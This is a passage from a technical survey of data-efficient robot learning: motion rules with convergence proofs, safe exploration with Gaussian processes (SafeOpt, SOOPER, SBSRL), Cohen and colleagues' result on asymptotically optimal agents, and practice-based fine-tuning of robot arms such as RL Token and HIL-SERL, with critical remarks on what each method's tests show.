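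This restriction serves as the strong prior in the bound that links data to prior knowledge. Unlike the prior of a large pretrained network, it is written down, and an inspector can check it by computing a few eigenvalues. However, it also prevents the robot from learning some useful movements. The rule allows only one velocity at each position, so a path cannot pass through the same position in two different directions, and V can never increase along a path.

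### Combining demonstrations into new tasks

A rule fitted in this way works for only one goal. A workshop with six stations has 30 routes between them, and demonstrating every route would undo much of the benefit of needing only a few demonstrations for each. *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks* (Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa, 2026) avoids this by reusing pieces of old demonstrations for routes that nobody has shown.

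They link one Gaussian region to another only if the motion at the first points at least partly towards the second and the two regions overlap sufficiently. In their experiments, the weight of a link is the squared distance divided by the cosine of the angle the robot must turn. A region 10 cm away at an angle of 60° has the same weight as one about 14 cm straight ahead. A standard route-finding algorithm then finds the path from start to goal with the lowest total weight.

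The program can turn this path into a motion in two ways. *Stitching* fits one new rule to the data along the path. *Chaining* fits a separate rule to each run of three stones and switches to the next rule as the hand passes the middle stone. Chaining allows paths that cross themselves, because the velocity depends on the active rule as well as the position. The convergence proof for chaining requires that every switch happens within a finite time and that the last rule leads to the goal.

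Freitag and colleagues tested both in simulation, with four random seeds. The ranges cover the variants of each method.

| Method | Small 2D set (30 tasks) | Large 2D set (182 tasks) | 3D set (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPV-DS alone | 20.0–20.8% | 13.7–19.1% | 28.3–35.8% |
| Stitching | 94.2–98.3% | 89.7–91.6% | 81.7–100% |
| Chaining | 97.5–99.2% | 94.1–97.4% | 97.5–100% |

A run counted as a success only if the program found a valid rule and the hand reached the goal within 1,000 simulated seconds. A run could therefore fail despite the proof of convergence, which applies only once a valid rule exists and doesn't limit how long the hand takes to arrive.

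Freitag and colleagues also used a real UR3e arm, with three demonstrations of two trajectories each. The arm then carried out two tasks that nobody had demonstrated. One combined all three demonstrations, and the other ran one of them backwards. Both methods completed both tasks, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs, so these trials show that the methods can work on a real arm but don't measure how often. Running a demonstration backwards also assumes that the motion can be reversed, which is reasonable for a hand moving between boxes but not for one pouring a drink.

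Adding a demonstration adds stones and links to the map, and the convergence proof holds for any valid rule built from the larger map. The route may change, though, because the new stones can offer a better path between two old stations. An observer who knew the old route could still predict where the robot ends up, but not necessarily how it gets there. Chaining is also harder to predict than stitching after a push, because it assumes the hand stays near the active segment.

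### From the hand to the joints

These rules set the velocity of the hand, which the arm must produce by turning its joints, and sometimes it can't. For example, if an arm with two half-metre links has to move its hand straight towards the shoulder at 10 cm per second, the elbow must turn at about 23° per second when it is bent by 60°, but at nearly 660° per second when the arm is almost straight, at a bend of 2°. The proof fails at such a position because the joint can't turn as fast as the rule requires, which is much the same reason that the X-15's tail surfaces fell behind their commands.

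A hand movement that suits one robot arm may be impossible for another. Gupta, Salunkhe and Billard, at the Swiss university EPFL, address this with a method they call *kinematic intelligence*, published in Science Robotics as "Demonstrate once, execute on many". According to EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* (2026), they recorded human movements with motion capture and converted them into general movement strategies. They also classified robot designs by how far the joints can move and which positions the arm must avoid. The method uses this classification to fit a strategy to each robot.

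In the main experiment, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt onto a workbench, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots reproduced the sequence, each handling different steps, and they still succeeded when the researchers reallocated the steps. EPFL describes the robots' behaviour as safe and predictable but gives no success rates. Safety here refers to the robot's own mechanical limits. These are worth building in because a manufacturer knows them exactly, but they do not account for a person standing beside the conveyor.

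### What can go wrong on the way to the goal

The convergence proof does not account for a person in the robot's way. If someone stands between the hand and its goal, the rule keeps commanding a velocity that may lead straight into them. The property that brings the robot back on course after a push also makes it keep pressing against a person it hits. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for obstacles that appear, or objects that move, after the demonstrations. They suggest adding obstacle avoidance, either when choosing the route or while the robot moves. This would help, but an avoidance rule that overrides the velocity could also stop the hand short of its goal, so the combined system would need a new convergence proof.

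The proof shows that the hand converges on the goal it is given, even if that goal is wrong. If a camera places a cup 3 cm too far to the left, the hand converges on a point 3 cm to the left of the cup. The proof concerns positions and velocities. It does not limit the force on a cup or a finger, which depends on the motors, their controller and the stiffness of whatever the hand touches. Freitag and colleagues' current method also does not control the hand's orientation, so a full glass could arrive at the right place upside down.

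Finally, the proof covers each movement but not the choice of goal, which someone must make. In the UR3e's first task, the goal was an object until the gripper had closed on it, and then a box.

### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

A system that performs whole tasks must also handle perception. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot arm 1,000 household tasks, involving 402 objects, from one demonstration each. The demonstrations took 17 hours, or about a minute per task.

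Their system, Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), also relies on a restriction that its designers chose, in this case a fixed split of every task into two phases. In the *alignment* phase, the hand moves to the right position relative to the object, and the path hardly matters. In the *interaction* phase, it does the actual work, such as pushing in a plug, and the exact movement matters a great deal. The system proceeds as follows:

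1. It uses the task description to find demonstrations of the same skill, then picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position.
2. It estimates how the object has moved or turned compared with the demonstration, and a motion planner brings the hand to the corresponding starting position.
3. It replays the recorded hand velocities without checking the result.

This arrangement works very well with little data. In a separate set of experiments, MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed every alternative tested, even when the alternatives had 50. One alternative was a single neural network that learned whole movements. But near 50 demonstrations, the methods that used the split levelled off while the single network was improving faster, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough data. MT3 replays one demonstration at a time, so it cannot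 produce a movement halfway between two stored movements.

The robot succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 trials on the thousand tasks and in 68% of 200 trials on 100 further tasks with new objects. These rates are lower than those for stitching and chaining, but comparing them would be unfair because the simulated hands received the exact position of their goal, while MT3 had to find real objects among 5 to 20 others.

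An expert evaluator traced the failures on the thousand tasks to their causes:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the object's position or orientation | 23.9% |
| Unsuitable demonstration retrieved | 22.3% |
| Object not separated correctly from the scene | 19.5% |
| Remaining failures, mostly because a held object sat differently in the gripper | 29% |

The published shares of failures add up to slightly less than 100%. About two thirds of the failures involved finding the object or choosing a demonstration, steps that a convergence proof assumes were done correctly. For example, the position estimator sometimes missed a kettle's spout and turned the hand by 180°. A proof that the hand reaches its target would not have prevented this error.

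The replay phase also could not adjust when fabric folded differently or a backpack's flap was stiffer than in the demonstration. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test obstacles in the robot's path, but they expect that replay would have ignored them and probably caused collisions. They rightly point out that MT3 is easier to inspect than a neural network that produces movements directly. A user can see the position the system has estimated and stop the robot before it moves. The user can also know the replayed hand movement in advance, but not how it will affect the object, and MT3 cannot correct itself if the object slips.

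The two trials per task give a good estimate of the average but very little information about any single task. At 95% confidence, a task that succeeded both times could still have a true failure rate of up to 78%. To show with the same confidence that a task fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 trials without a failure. For a thousand tasks at a minute per trial, that would take nearly seven months of continuous testing, compared with 17 hours for the demonstrations.

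## Learning a controller from seconds of data without leaving the known safe region

A robot can also learn a movement that nobody has shown it, by trying actions and measuring the results. PILCO, a program Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, does this with very little experience. Its usual test is the *cart-pole*, in which the program must push a cart back and forth along a track until the pole hanging from it swings up and balances upside down. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports that PILCO learned this on a real cart in a handful of trials, with 17.5 seconds of experience in total. The designers chose the form of the controller and a measure of success, and otherwise used the same settings as for other tasks.

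PILCO does not restrict what the cart does while it learns. This is acceptable because the pole can fall over many times without harm. For machines that can break, later researchers used the same kind of model to work out which actions are safe to try.

### A prediction with an error bar

PILCO's model of the machine is a *Gaussian process*. Given a state and an action, it returns a prediction of the next state and a standard deviation, which serves as an error bar. The model rests on an assumption of smoothness, that similar actions in similar states have similar results. A function called the *kernel* makes this precise. A common choice is

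k(z, z′) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

Here z and z′ are two combinations of state and action, d is the distance between them, and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which results stay similar. Suppose the model predicts m(z) before it has any data. After one measurement y₁ at z₁, with noise of variance s², the new prediction μ and variance σ² are

μ(z) = m(z) + k(z, z₁)(y₁ − m(z₁)) / (k(z₁, z₁) + s²)

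σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + s²)

With negligible noise and a standard deviation of 1 at the start, a single measurement has these effects:

| Distance from the measurement | Share of the correction that carries over | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5ℓ | 88% | 0.47 |
| ℓ | 61% | 0.80 |
| 2ℓ | 14% | 0.99 |

This standard deviation measures *model uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. The formula for σ² does not include the measured value y₁, so a program can calculate how much a measurement will reduce the uncertainty before taking it. But for the same reason, a surprising result doesn't widen the error bar unless someone also revises the kernel.

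### Why the error bar saves data

*Model-Based Policy Search for Automatic Tuning of Multivariate PID Controllers* (2017) describes PILCO's procedure:

1. Run the current policy on the real machine and record what happens. The first policy is random.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data so far.
3. Use the model to predict a whole trial, step by step. Each step gives a range of possible states, which the program approximates by a bell curve.
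4. Calculate the expected cost of the trial and how it changes with each parameter of the policy. Adjust the parameters to lower the cost.
5. Return to the first step.

A model without error bars gives a single prediction even for states the machine has never visited. The program may then find a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong about those states, and it must run a real trial to discover the error.

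An error bar lets the program account for the chance of such errors. Suppose the reward for ending a trial at distance x from the target is exp(−x²/2), a bell-shaped reward like the one in the cart-pole experiments of *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020). A policy that the model expects to end exactly on target has an expected reward of 1 if the prediction is certain, but only 0.45 if the prediction has a standard deviation of 2. For a policy expected to end four units away, the same uncertainty raises the expected reward from 0.0003 to 0.09. The program therefore favors well-understood movements once it can reach the target, and uncertain ones when no well-understood movement ends close to it.

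*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) tested how much it helps to account for model uncertainty when planning, using a simulated cart-pole. PILCO needed about four trials, or 16 seconds of data, to find a working policy. Black-DROPS, another program that accounts for this uncertainty, needed five. Versions of Black-DROPS that ignored the uncertainty needed more data, and their results varied more. The benefit was smaller for a pendulum without a cart, so it depends on the task.

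PILCO reduces the time needed on the robot but not the computing time. *Model-based Path Integral Stochastic Control* (2014), which promotes a competing method, calls PILCO's data efficiency impressive and its learning slow.

### Acting only where the pessimistic estimate is safe

PILCO's preference for uncertain movements when it is far from the target could destroy a fragile machine. SafeOpt, a general method that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015 for optimising an unknown function safely, also uses the error bar to decide which trials to allow. Engineers later used it to tune the settings of robot controllers. Suppose the setting is how hard the cart pushes, and the *margin* is how much track remains when the cart stops. A negative margin means a crash. The method works roughly as follows:

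1. Start with at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe.
2. Use a Gaussian process to predict the margin μ and its standard deviation σ for every other setting.
3. Permit only settings for which μ − βσ is at least zero, where β is the chosen degree of caution.
4. Among these, try one that might perform better or whose result might make further settings permissible.
5. Update the model and repeat until no permitted trial would be useful.

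When β = 2 and the predicted margin is 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a pessimistic margin of 0.3, so the cart may try the setting. A standard deviation of 0.4 gives a pessimistic margin of −0.3, so the setting stays forbidden until data from nearby settings reduce the uncertainty.

The kernel determines how near those data must be. Suppose the model initially predicts a margin of 0.5 for every setting, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard deviation must fall to 0.25 before a setting is permitted, and one accurate measurement of 0.5 achieves this for all settings within 0.7ℓ. If a measurement at the edge of this region also gives 0.5, the edge moves out by at least another 0.7ℓ. If the starting measurement is only 0.2, the permitted region extends 0.27ℓ from it. The region therefore grows more slowly where the measured margin is small.

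R-MAX explores by treating every untried action as the best possible, whereas SafeOpt must judge safety by the worst plausible case, even when trying an option would reveal more about performance.

In SafeOpt, each trial has one setting and one result. A moving robot is harder to protect, because a harmless action can lead to a state from which no safe action remains. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with a Lyapunov function, the energy function used in the earlier stability proofs. The robot stays in a region where this energy falls at every step, even under the pessimistic prediction, so its controller can always bring it back. Measurements inside the region shrink the error bars and let the region grow.

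*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) states that methods like SafeOpt can handle only a few parameters. The 2017 method needs someone to reset the machine at every time step, and it divides the possible states into a grid. With 100 values per variable, the cart-pole's four variables give 100 million grid points, and a model car's seven give 100 trillion.

### Two successors from 2026

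Two algorithms from ETH Zurich avoid the grid by evaluating whole policies. Both treat the task as a constrained MDP, but they apply the limit on expected cost to every episode of learning, including the first.

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a safe but overcautious policy, which engineers can obtain from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, SOOPER adds the safety penalty so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future penalty if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below a set limit, the robot takes the action; otherwise, it follows the cautious policy. For example, with a limit of 10 and a penalty so far of 4, the robot would take an action with an estimated future penalty of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7.

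The agent improves by practising in a model of the machine. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would collect. This teaches the agent to act in ways that do not trigger a takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states enlarges the set of safe policies.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost during learning relative to the best policy that stays within the limit. When the model can learn the machine efficiently enough, this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

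*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that works without a cautious backup policy. It draws many possible versions of the machine from the Gaussian process, then looks for a policy with a high predicted reward whose expected cost stays within a slightly reduced limit in every version. As data arrive, SBSRL corrects any version that falls outside the current error bars.

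The policy must also visit states uncertain enough to be informative, and learning ends when no safe policy visits such states. The proof shows that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and learning ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy then performs nearly as well as the best one the agent can reach through a series of safe changes.

Both groups tested their algorithms on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind some tyres, with 60 control decisions a second.

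| | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge for the car | A policy trained in a physics simulator | 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving |
| Repetitions on the car | 5 | 3, with 75 episodes each |
| Reward on the car | About twice that of the starting policy | Higher than that of the starting policy |
| Cost on the car | Within the limit throughout | Within the limit throughout |
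| Simulated tests | Within the limit on all five tasks with altered physics | Within the limit on the pendulum and cart-pole, with five repetitions |

SBSRL needs a large part of its data, 25,000 steps, before safe learning can begin. Wendl and colleagues used the same amount in a further test and put it at roughly ten minutes of driving, about 34 times as long as PILCO's entire experience on the real cart.

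The starting policy also speeds up learning. When Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a simulated navigation task, agents that learned their policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes. Another agent began with the trained policy but could only brake when in danger. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

Vignola and colleagues also tested a version of SBSRL that applied the limit only to the model's average prediction. This version exceeded the limit on both simulated tasks and had higher costs on the car, which is good evidence that the error bars contribute to safety. They also report that SBSRL earned higher rewards than SOOPER on a wider set of simulated tasks, but the comparison is not independent because four researchers worked on both algorithms.

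Pessimism can also slow learning more than necessary. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms are pessimistic about reward and safety separately. If errors in the two estimates tend to go in opposite directions, both are unlikely to be too optimistic at once, so being pessimistic about both discourages the agent from trying good actions.

COP-Q applies full caution to the safety estimate, then adjusts the reward estimate for the correlation between the two. If the estimates are equally uncertain, equally weighted and have a correlation of −0.8, COP-Q lowers the safety estimate by 0.71 units of caution but raises the reward estimate by 0.14. If they were uncorrelated, it would lower both by 0.71. In simulated walking and navigation tasks, Li and colleagues report strong safety and sample efficiency at least as good as that of the methods they compared it with.

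### What the guarantee depends on

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the problem has no solution without prior knowledge, since nobody can certify a policy as safe for a machine that might do anything. Their proof requires at least one policy that is safe for every version of the machine that the prior allows. Engineers must establish this by other means, such as simulation or a person driving carefully, and the proof does not protect against mistakes at that stage.

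The smoothness assumption must also be right. Suppose engineers choose a length scale twice the true one. In the example above, the program would permit a setting 0.7ℓ from its only measurement because it would calculate a pessimistic margin of about zero. With the correct length scale, that margin would be −0.24. The data may not reveal the mistake, because the machine has not yet tried settings where the difference matters. Icy patches on a floor and robot collisions are especially difficult cases, since a tiny change in position can completely change the result.

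Even with the right kernel, two standard deviations are not enough for a strong guarantee. A setting with a pessimistic margin of exactly zero still has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If a robot tried 100 such settings with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be 90%. The proof for SBSRL therefore uses

β = B + √(2(G + 1 + ln(n/δ)))

where B limits how far the machine can differ from the prior prediction, G is the most information that the data so far could have provided, n is the number of state variables and δ is the permitted chance that the error bars fail. With B = 1, G = 10, n = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 6.5. If SafeOpt used this value, the setting with a predicted margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a pessimistic margin of about −0.15, and the cart could not try it.

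SBSRL also needs at least one of its sampled versions to be very close to the real machine. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough in any one of the four state variables, independently of the others, it has a one-in-100-million chance of being close enough in all four. About 300 million samples are then needed for a 95% chance of finding a match.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions in their tests with Gaussian processes. They say the number from their theory is a conservative worst case and that far fewer were enough in practice. In their main tests, they also drew the versions with a faster method that the proof doesn't cover.

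For the car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and used the disagreement between them as the error bar. A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so going from 175 points to 25,000 would multiply it by about three million. But the five networks can agree and all be wrong, and Vignola and colleagues state that the proofs do not cover this version. SOOPER's practical version also uses neural networks. The car tests show that the approach can work on a real machine, but the guarantees apply to versions that would be much harder to run there.

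The guarantee covers only expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. In the SBSRL test, the cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. Both proofs also assume that the machine doesn't change. If the car's tyres wear down, the old data still shrink the error bars, even though they no longer describe the car accurately.

Under these assumptions, learning makes the agent easier to predict. The error bars give an observer a forecast before each trial, and they narrow as data accumulate. The observer can stop the machine if results fall outside them too often.

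### Why an agent that must always become optimal is in danger

SOOPER and SBSRL assume a lot about the machine. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens to an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment. They studied *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents, whose behaviour in any such environment is certain to approach the best possible from their current situation.

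They argue, roughly, that however much the agent has seen, it can't rule out that some neglected course of action now leads to a much higher reward. Trying it once isn't enough, because the environment may change. An agent that is certain to become optimal everywhere must therefore keep trying every course of action whenever the relevant circumstances recur.

If one of these actions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is 0.7%, and with unlimited attempts that chance falls to zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunity to destroy itself stops recurring. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated* because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated.

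The proof assumes that the agent can't obtain nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that could would have no reason to look for anything better. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

Being "incapacitated" need not be as bad as it sounds. If engineers fenced off a stairwell, a robot that could no longer reach the stairs would count as incapacitated with respect to falling down them, but it could still do its work. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word does not suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself. The theorem also sets no time limit on the destruction, which might come long after the robot has worn out.

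But the theorem is evidence against the common assumption that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that better AI will not remove the problem, because the danger comes from the performance guarantee the agent is designed to meet.

### What a mentor or prior knowledge gives up

Cohen and colleagues address this problem by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf, and it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. Over time, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

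However, Mentee is only guaranteed to match the mentor, so it may never discover a better method if the mentor doesn't. The mentor also takes on the risk of exploring, so this approach protects the agent only if the mentor already knows which actions are dangerous; a reckless mentor could destroy the robot before it learned anything.

SOOPER and SBSRL use prior knowledge instead of a mentor who is always available. They use it to rule out most conceivable machines in advance, so they do not have to test every possibility. If they rule out the real machine, the guarantee no longer applies.

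SBSRL may also miss good policies that lie beyond unsafe ones. For example, a two-legged robot might be stable when it walks and when it runs, but fall at speeds in between. If every gradual change from walking to running passes through those speeds, a robot that starts by walking will never learn to run. SBSRL's guarantee is relative only to the policies it can reach safely, so the best walking policy would satisfy it. To teach the robot to run, engineers would have to supply a safe running policy from elsewhere, such as a simulator.

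## Robot arms that improve through minutes or hours of practice

Methods that rely on smoothness to prove each trial safe are hard to apply to tasks like plugging in a cable, because a connector that is a fraction of a millimetre off can catch on the edge of the socket and not go in. Some robot arms have still learned such tasks within minutes or hours of practice. They start with a policy that already works some of the time and practise small variations on its movements, often with a person ready to take over. No proof covers this kind of practice, so the evidence about its safety and reliability comes from counting successful and failed attempts.

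### Editing the movements of a frozen model

The robot in *RL Token* (2026) starts practising with an existing policy, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence first adjusted the company's π0.6 model to each task, using 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations by people who steered the robot remotely. The adjusted model could do most of each task but was slow and unreliable in the last millimetre.

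Further training of the whole model could take too much data and computing for a few hours of practice. Xu and colleagues therefore froze it and trained two much smaller networks, an *actor* that chooses movements and a *critic* that estimates the reward they will lead to. The system works as follows:

1. The frozen VLA receives the camera images and proposes the next second of movement, as a sequence of 50 actions.
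2. Another network compresses the VLA's internal state into a short list of numbers, the *RL token*. Xu and colleagues trained it together with a network that had to reconstruct the internal state from the token, so the token had to keep the important information.
3. The actor receives the token, the position of the arm and the proposal. It returns an edited version of the first ten actions, which cover a fifth of a second.
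4. The robot carries out the edited actions, and the system stores the result.
5. At the end of the attempt, a person marks it as a success, for a reward of 1, or as a failure, for no reward.
6. The critic learns from the stored attempts to predict the reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

The actor learns by minimising

E[−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²]

Here x is the token together with the arm's position, a is the edited sequence of actions, ã is the VLA's proposal and Q is the critic's estimate. The second term is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between a and ã, and the coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

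If moving the plug sideways raises the critic's estimate by 0.1 per millimetre, the best correction is 0.1/(2β) millimetres, which is 1 mm when β is 0.05 and 0.1 mm when β is 0.5. A high β limits the harm from the critic's errors but leaves little room for improvement, while a low β allows large corrections even early in practice, when the critic has few attempts to learn from. When Xu and colleagues set β to zero, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of the system. They also tested a stricter method that can only choose among movements the VLA could have produced. It succeeded about as often on an Ethernet task but gained much less speed.

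The penalty discourages large departures from the proposal but does not forbid them, so it is not a safety constraint. The actor will still make a large departure if the critic's estimate rises steeply enough. The penalty also measures distance from the proposal, not from any danger. A 1 mm correction receives the same penalty in open air as it does against a pane of glass, and if the proposal itself is dangerous, staying close to it does not help.

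### Four tasks and up to five hours of practice

Xu and colleagues tested the system on four tasks: driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. The screw task is especially difficult because the tip of the screwdriver is 10 cm from the robot's grip, which magnifies any error in the wrist's angle.

Each task takes 30 to 120 seconds, but the robot practised mainly the hardest 5 to 20 seconds. During practice, a person decided when the actor should take over from the VLA, marked the results and could steer the arm when it ran into difficulty. When the person steered, the system stored their actions in place of the VLA's proposal, so the penalty pulled the actor towards the correction.

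The robot made between 400 and 1,000 attempts at each task, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of data. Training took longer than that because the robot was not collecting data the whole time. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the Ethernet training took two hours to produce 15 minutes of data, and the rest of the time went to resets and other overhead.

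Practice raised the success rate on the screw task from 20% to 65%. Success rates on the Ethernet and charger tasks were already high, but the robot completed their hardest phase about three times as fast. The robot succeeded less often on whole tasks from its normal starting position because earlier errors carried over. Practice still raised success on whole tasks by a reported 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie.

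The company measured all of this itself, on its own robots, with 50 test attempts per task for the hardest phase. The 65% figure is either rounded or based on a different number of attempts, because 65% of 50 is not a whole number. If it is based on 50 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 51% to 77%. The improvement is therefore real, but the practised robot could still fail about half the time.

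The company also ran the rival methods itself. One of them, HIL-SERL, learned almost nothing on the Ethernet task, but it sent commands five times as often as in its original design and lacked the usual box that limits where the arm can explore. The comparison shows that HIL-SERL does not suit this set-up, but it does not show that HIL-SERL is a worse method in general.

### Where the speed came from

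On the Ethernet task, the frozen VLA needed a median of 228 time steps, people steering the arm needed 146, and the practised policy needed 66, or about 1.3 seconds. Half of the practised policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. Practice only halved the mean number of steps, which suggests that a few attempts remained slow.

The VLA often approached the socket, backed off, adjusted and tried again, sometimes several times. The practised policy usually inserted the connector in one smooth motion. When it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slid in, a technique that did not appear in the demonstrations.

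Practice favours speed because of how the reward works. The robot receives 1 for a success at any time, but the discount factor makes a later success worth less. If the factor were 0.99 per time step, a success after 66 steps would be worth 0.52 and one after 228 steps only 0.10. Backing off to check the alignment therefore reduces the discounted reward, while pressing harder doesn't, because the reward doesn't include force. This may be harmless for an Ethernet plug, but with a brittle part, engineers would need to limit the force separately. Xu and colleagues report success and speed but not how often the arm hit something or how hard it pressed.

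### Earlier robots that practised

Smith and colleagues' *A Walk in the Park* (2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes, using fewer than 20,000 samples, or roughly 17 minutes of data. After 5 minutes it could inch forward unsteadily. After 10 minutes it took fairly large steps but could not keep its balance, and after 15 minutes it settled on more cautious steps that kept it upright. The robot gained speed before it gained balance, so someone who judged its safety by how well it was moving would have been wrong at minute 10. It also fell much less often on memory foam than on hard, flat ground, where a fall matters more.

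Robot arms handle tasks in which random movements almost never succeed, so they need more guidance. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets a person take over whenever the robot makes a mistake. It learns from both its own attempts and these corrections. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as assembling parts of a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained only by imitation on the same amount of human data.

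For tasks with contact, HIL-SERL also uses a low-level controller, separate from the learned policy, to limit force. The controller pulls the hand towards its commanded position like a spring, and it limits how far that position can be from the hand's current one. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit is 1 cm, the pull can't exceed 10 newtons, whatever the policy commands. Engineers can check this limit without understanding the neural network. For fast, dynamic tasks, however, Luo and colleagues let the policy command forces directly.

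### Other ways to limit practice

Physical Intelligence had earlier trained a whole VLA, *π∗0.6* (2025), through practice. A second network estimated how many steps remained until the task was complete, and actions that improved the estimate counted as good. The model learned from actions labeled good or bad, and engineers then instructed it to produce only good ones. People also corrected its large mistakes. The company reports that practice more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and that the robot made espresso from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm. It also reports a success rate above 90% but doesn't say how many trials this is based on.

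Engineers can undo RL Token training by switching off the actor, which leaves the original VLA, but they need an earlier copy of the model to undo full-model training. Full-model training also changes weights that the robot uses throughout the task, so testers have reason to recheck even the steps that already worked.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained a smaller policy for each of eight tasks, including pouring, juicing oranges, and folding towels and boxes. The policy first imitated people, then improved through repeated training on stored attempts, and finally practised for a shorter time with immediate updates. The training rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. This keeps the policy close to its version before the update, whereas RL Token keeps the actor close to a VLA that never changes. If the fraction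 is 20%, ten updates can still make an action about six times as likely, so the policy can move far from what people demonstrated.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a program called AutoSERL replaces the person who corrects the robot. The program compares the hand's position with a section of a single demonstrated path. If the hand strays more than 2 cm and the nearest point on the path lies ahead, the program moves it back to the path. If the hand gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In the main experiments, the program stops intervening once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

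The design of such a safeguard affects how well the robot learns. When Liu and colleagues removed only the replay step, the robot learned worse than with no automatic guidance, apparently because the program kept steering it into positions where it got stuck. When they left the interventions on throughout training in a drawer-opening task, performance rose and then declined.

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, limit the actions themselves. A two-armed mobile robot first learns a set of reusable movements in a rough simulator, where it loses reward for collisions, excessive force and abrupt actions. It then practises on the real task by choosing among these movements, without any demonstrations. Hu and colleagues also counted safety violations during 50 minutes of real practice on each of four tasks:

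| Method | Violations over four tasks | Successes in 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 5 | 33 |
| Learning from scratch on the robot (SERL) | 45 | 0 |
| Training on the task in simulation, then on the robot (RLPD) | 130 | 9 |

The robot that had trained on the task in simulation had almost three times as many violations as the one that started from scratch, possibly because it approached the board or table more often, while the other rarely got close enough to hit anything. In SLAC, prior experience made practice safer because it restricted the available movements and because the designers had included safety in the simulated reward. Even so, SLAC averaged one violation every 40 minutes, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but would be a lot in a kitchen.

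### What a thousand successes show

These systems need very different amounts of data, and their developers tested them to different extents:

| System | Preparation | Practice on the robot | Tests after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL Token | Pretrained VLA and 1–10 hours of demonstrations per task | 15 minutes to 5 hours per task | 50 per task, on the hardest phase |
| RL-100 | 804 demonstrations, 12.5 hours in total | 85 hours in total for eight tasks | Mostly 50 per task and version of the policy |
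| AutoSERL | One demonstration per task | 8–45 minutes per task | 50 per task |
| SLAC | 10 million simulated steps | 50 minutes per task | 10 per task |

RL-100 reports the most striking result, 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. But the trials cover eight tasks and two versions of the policy, a slower one with 450 trials and a faster one with 550, so this bound applies only to a similar mix of tasks and versions.

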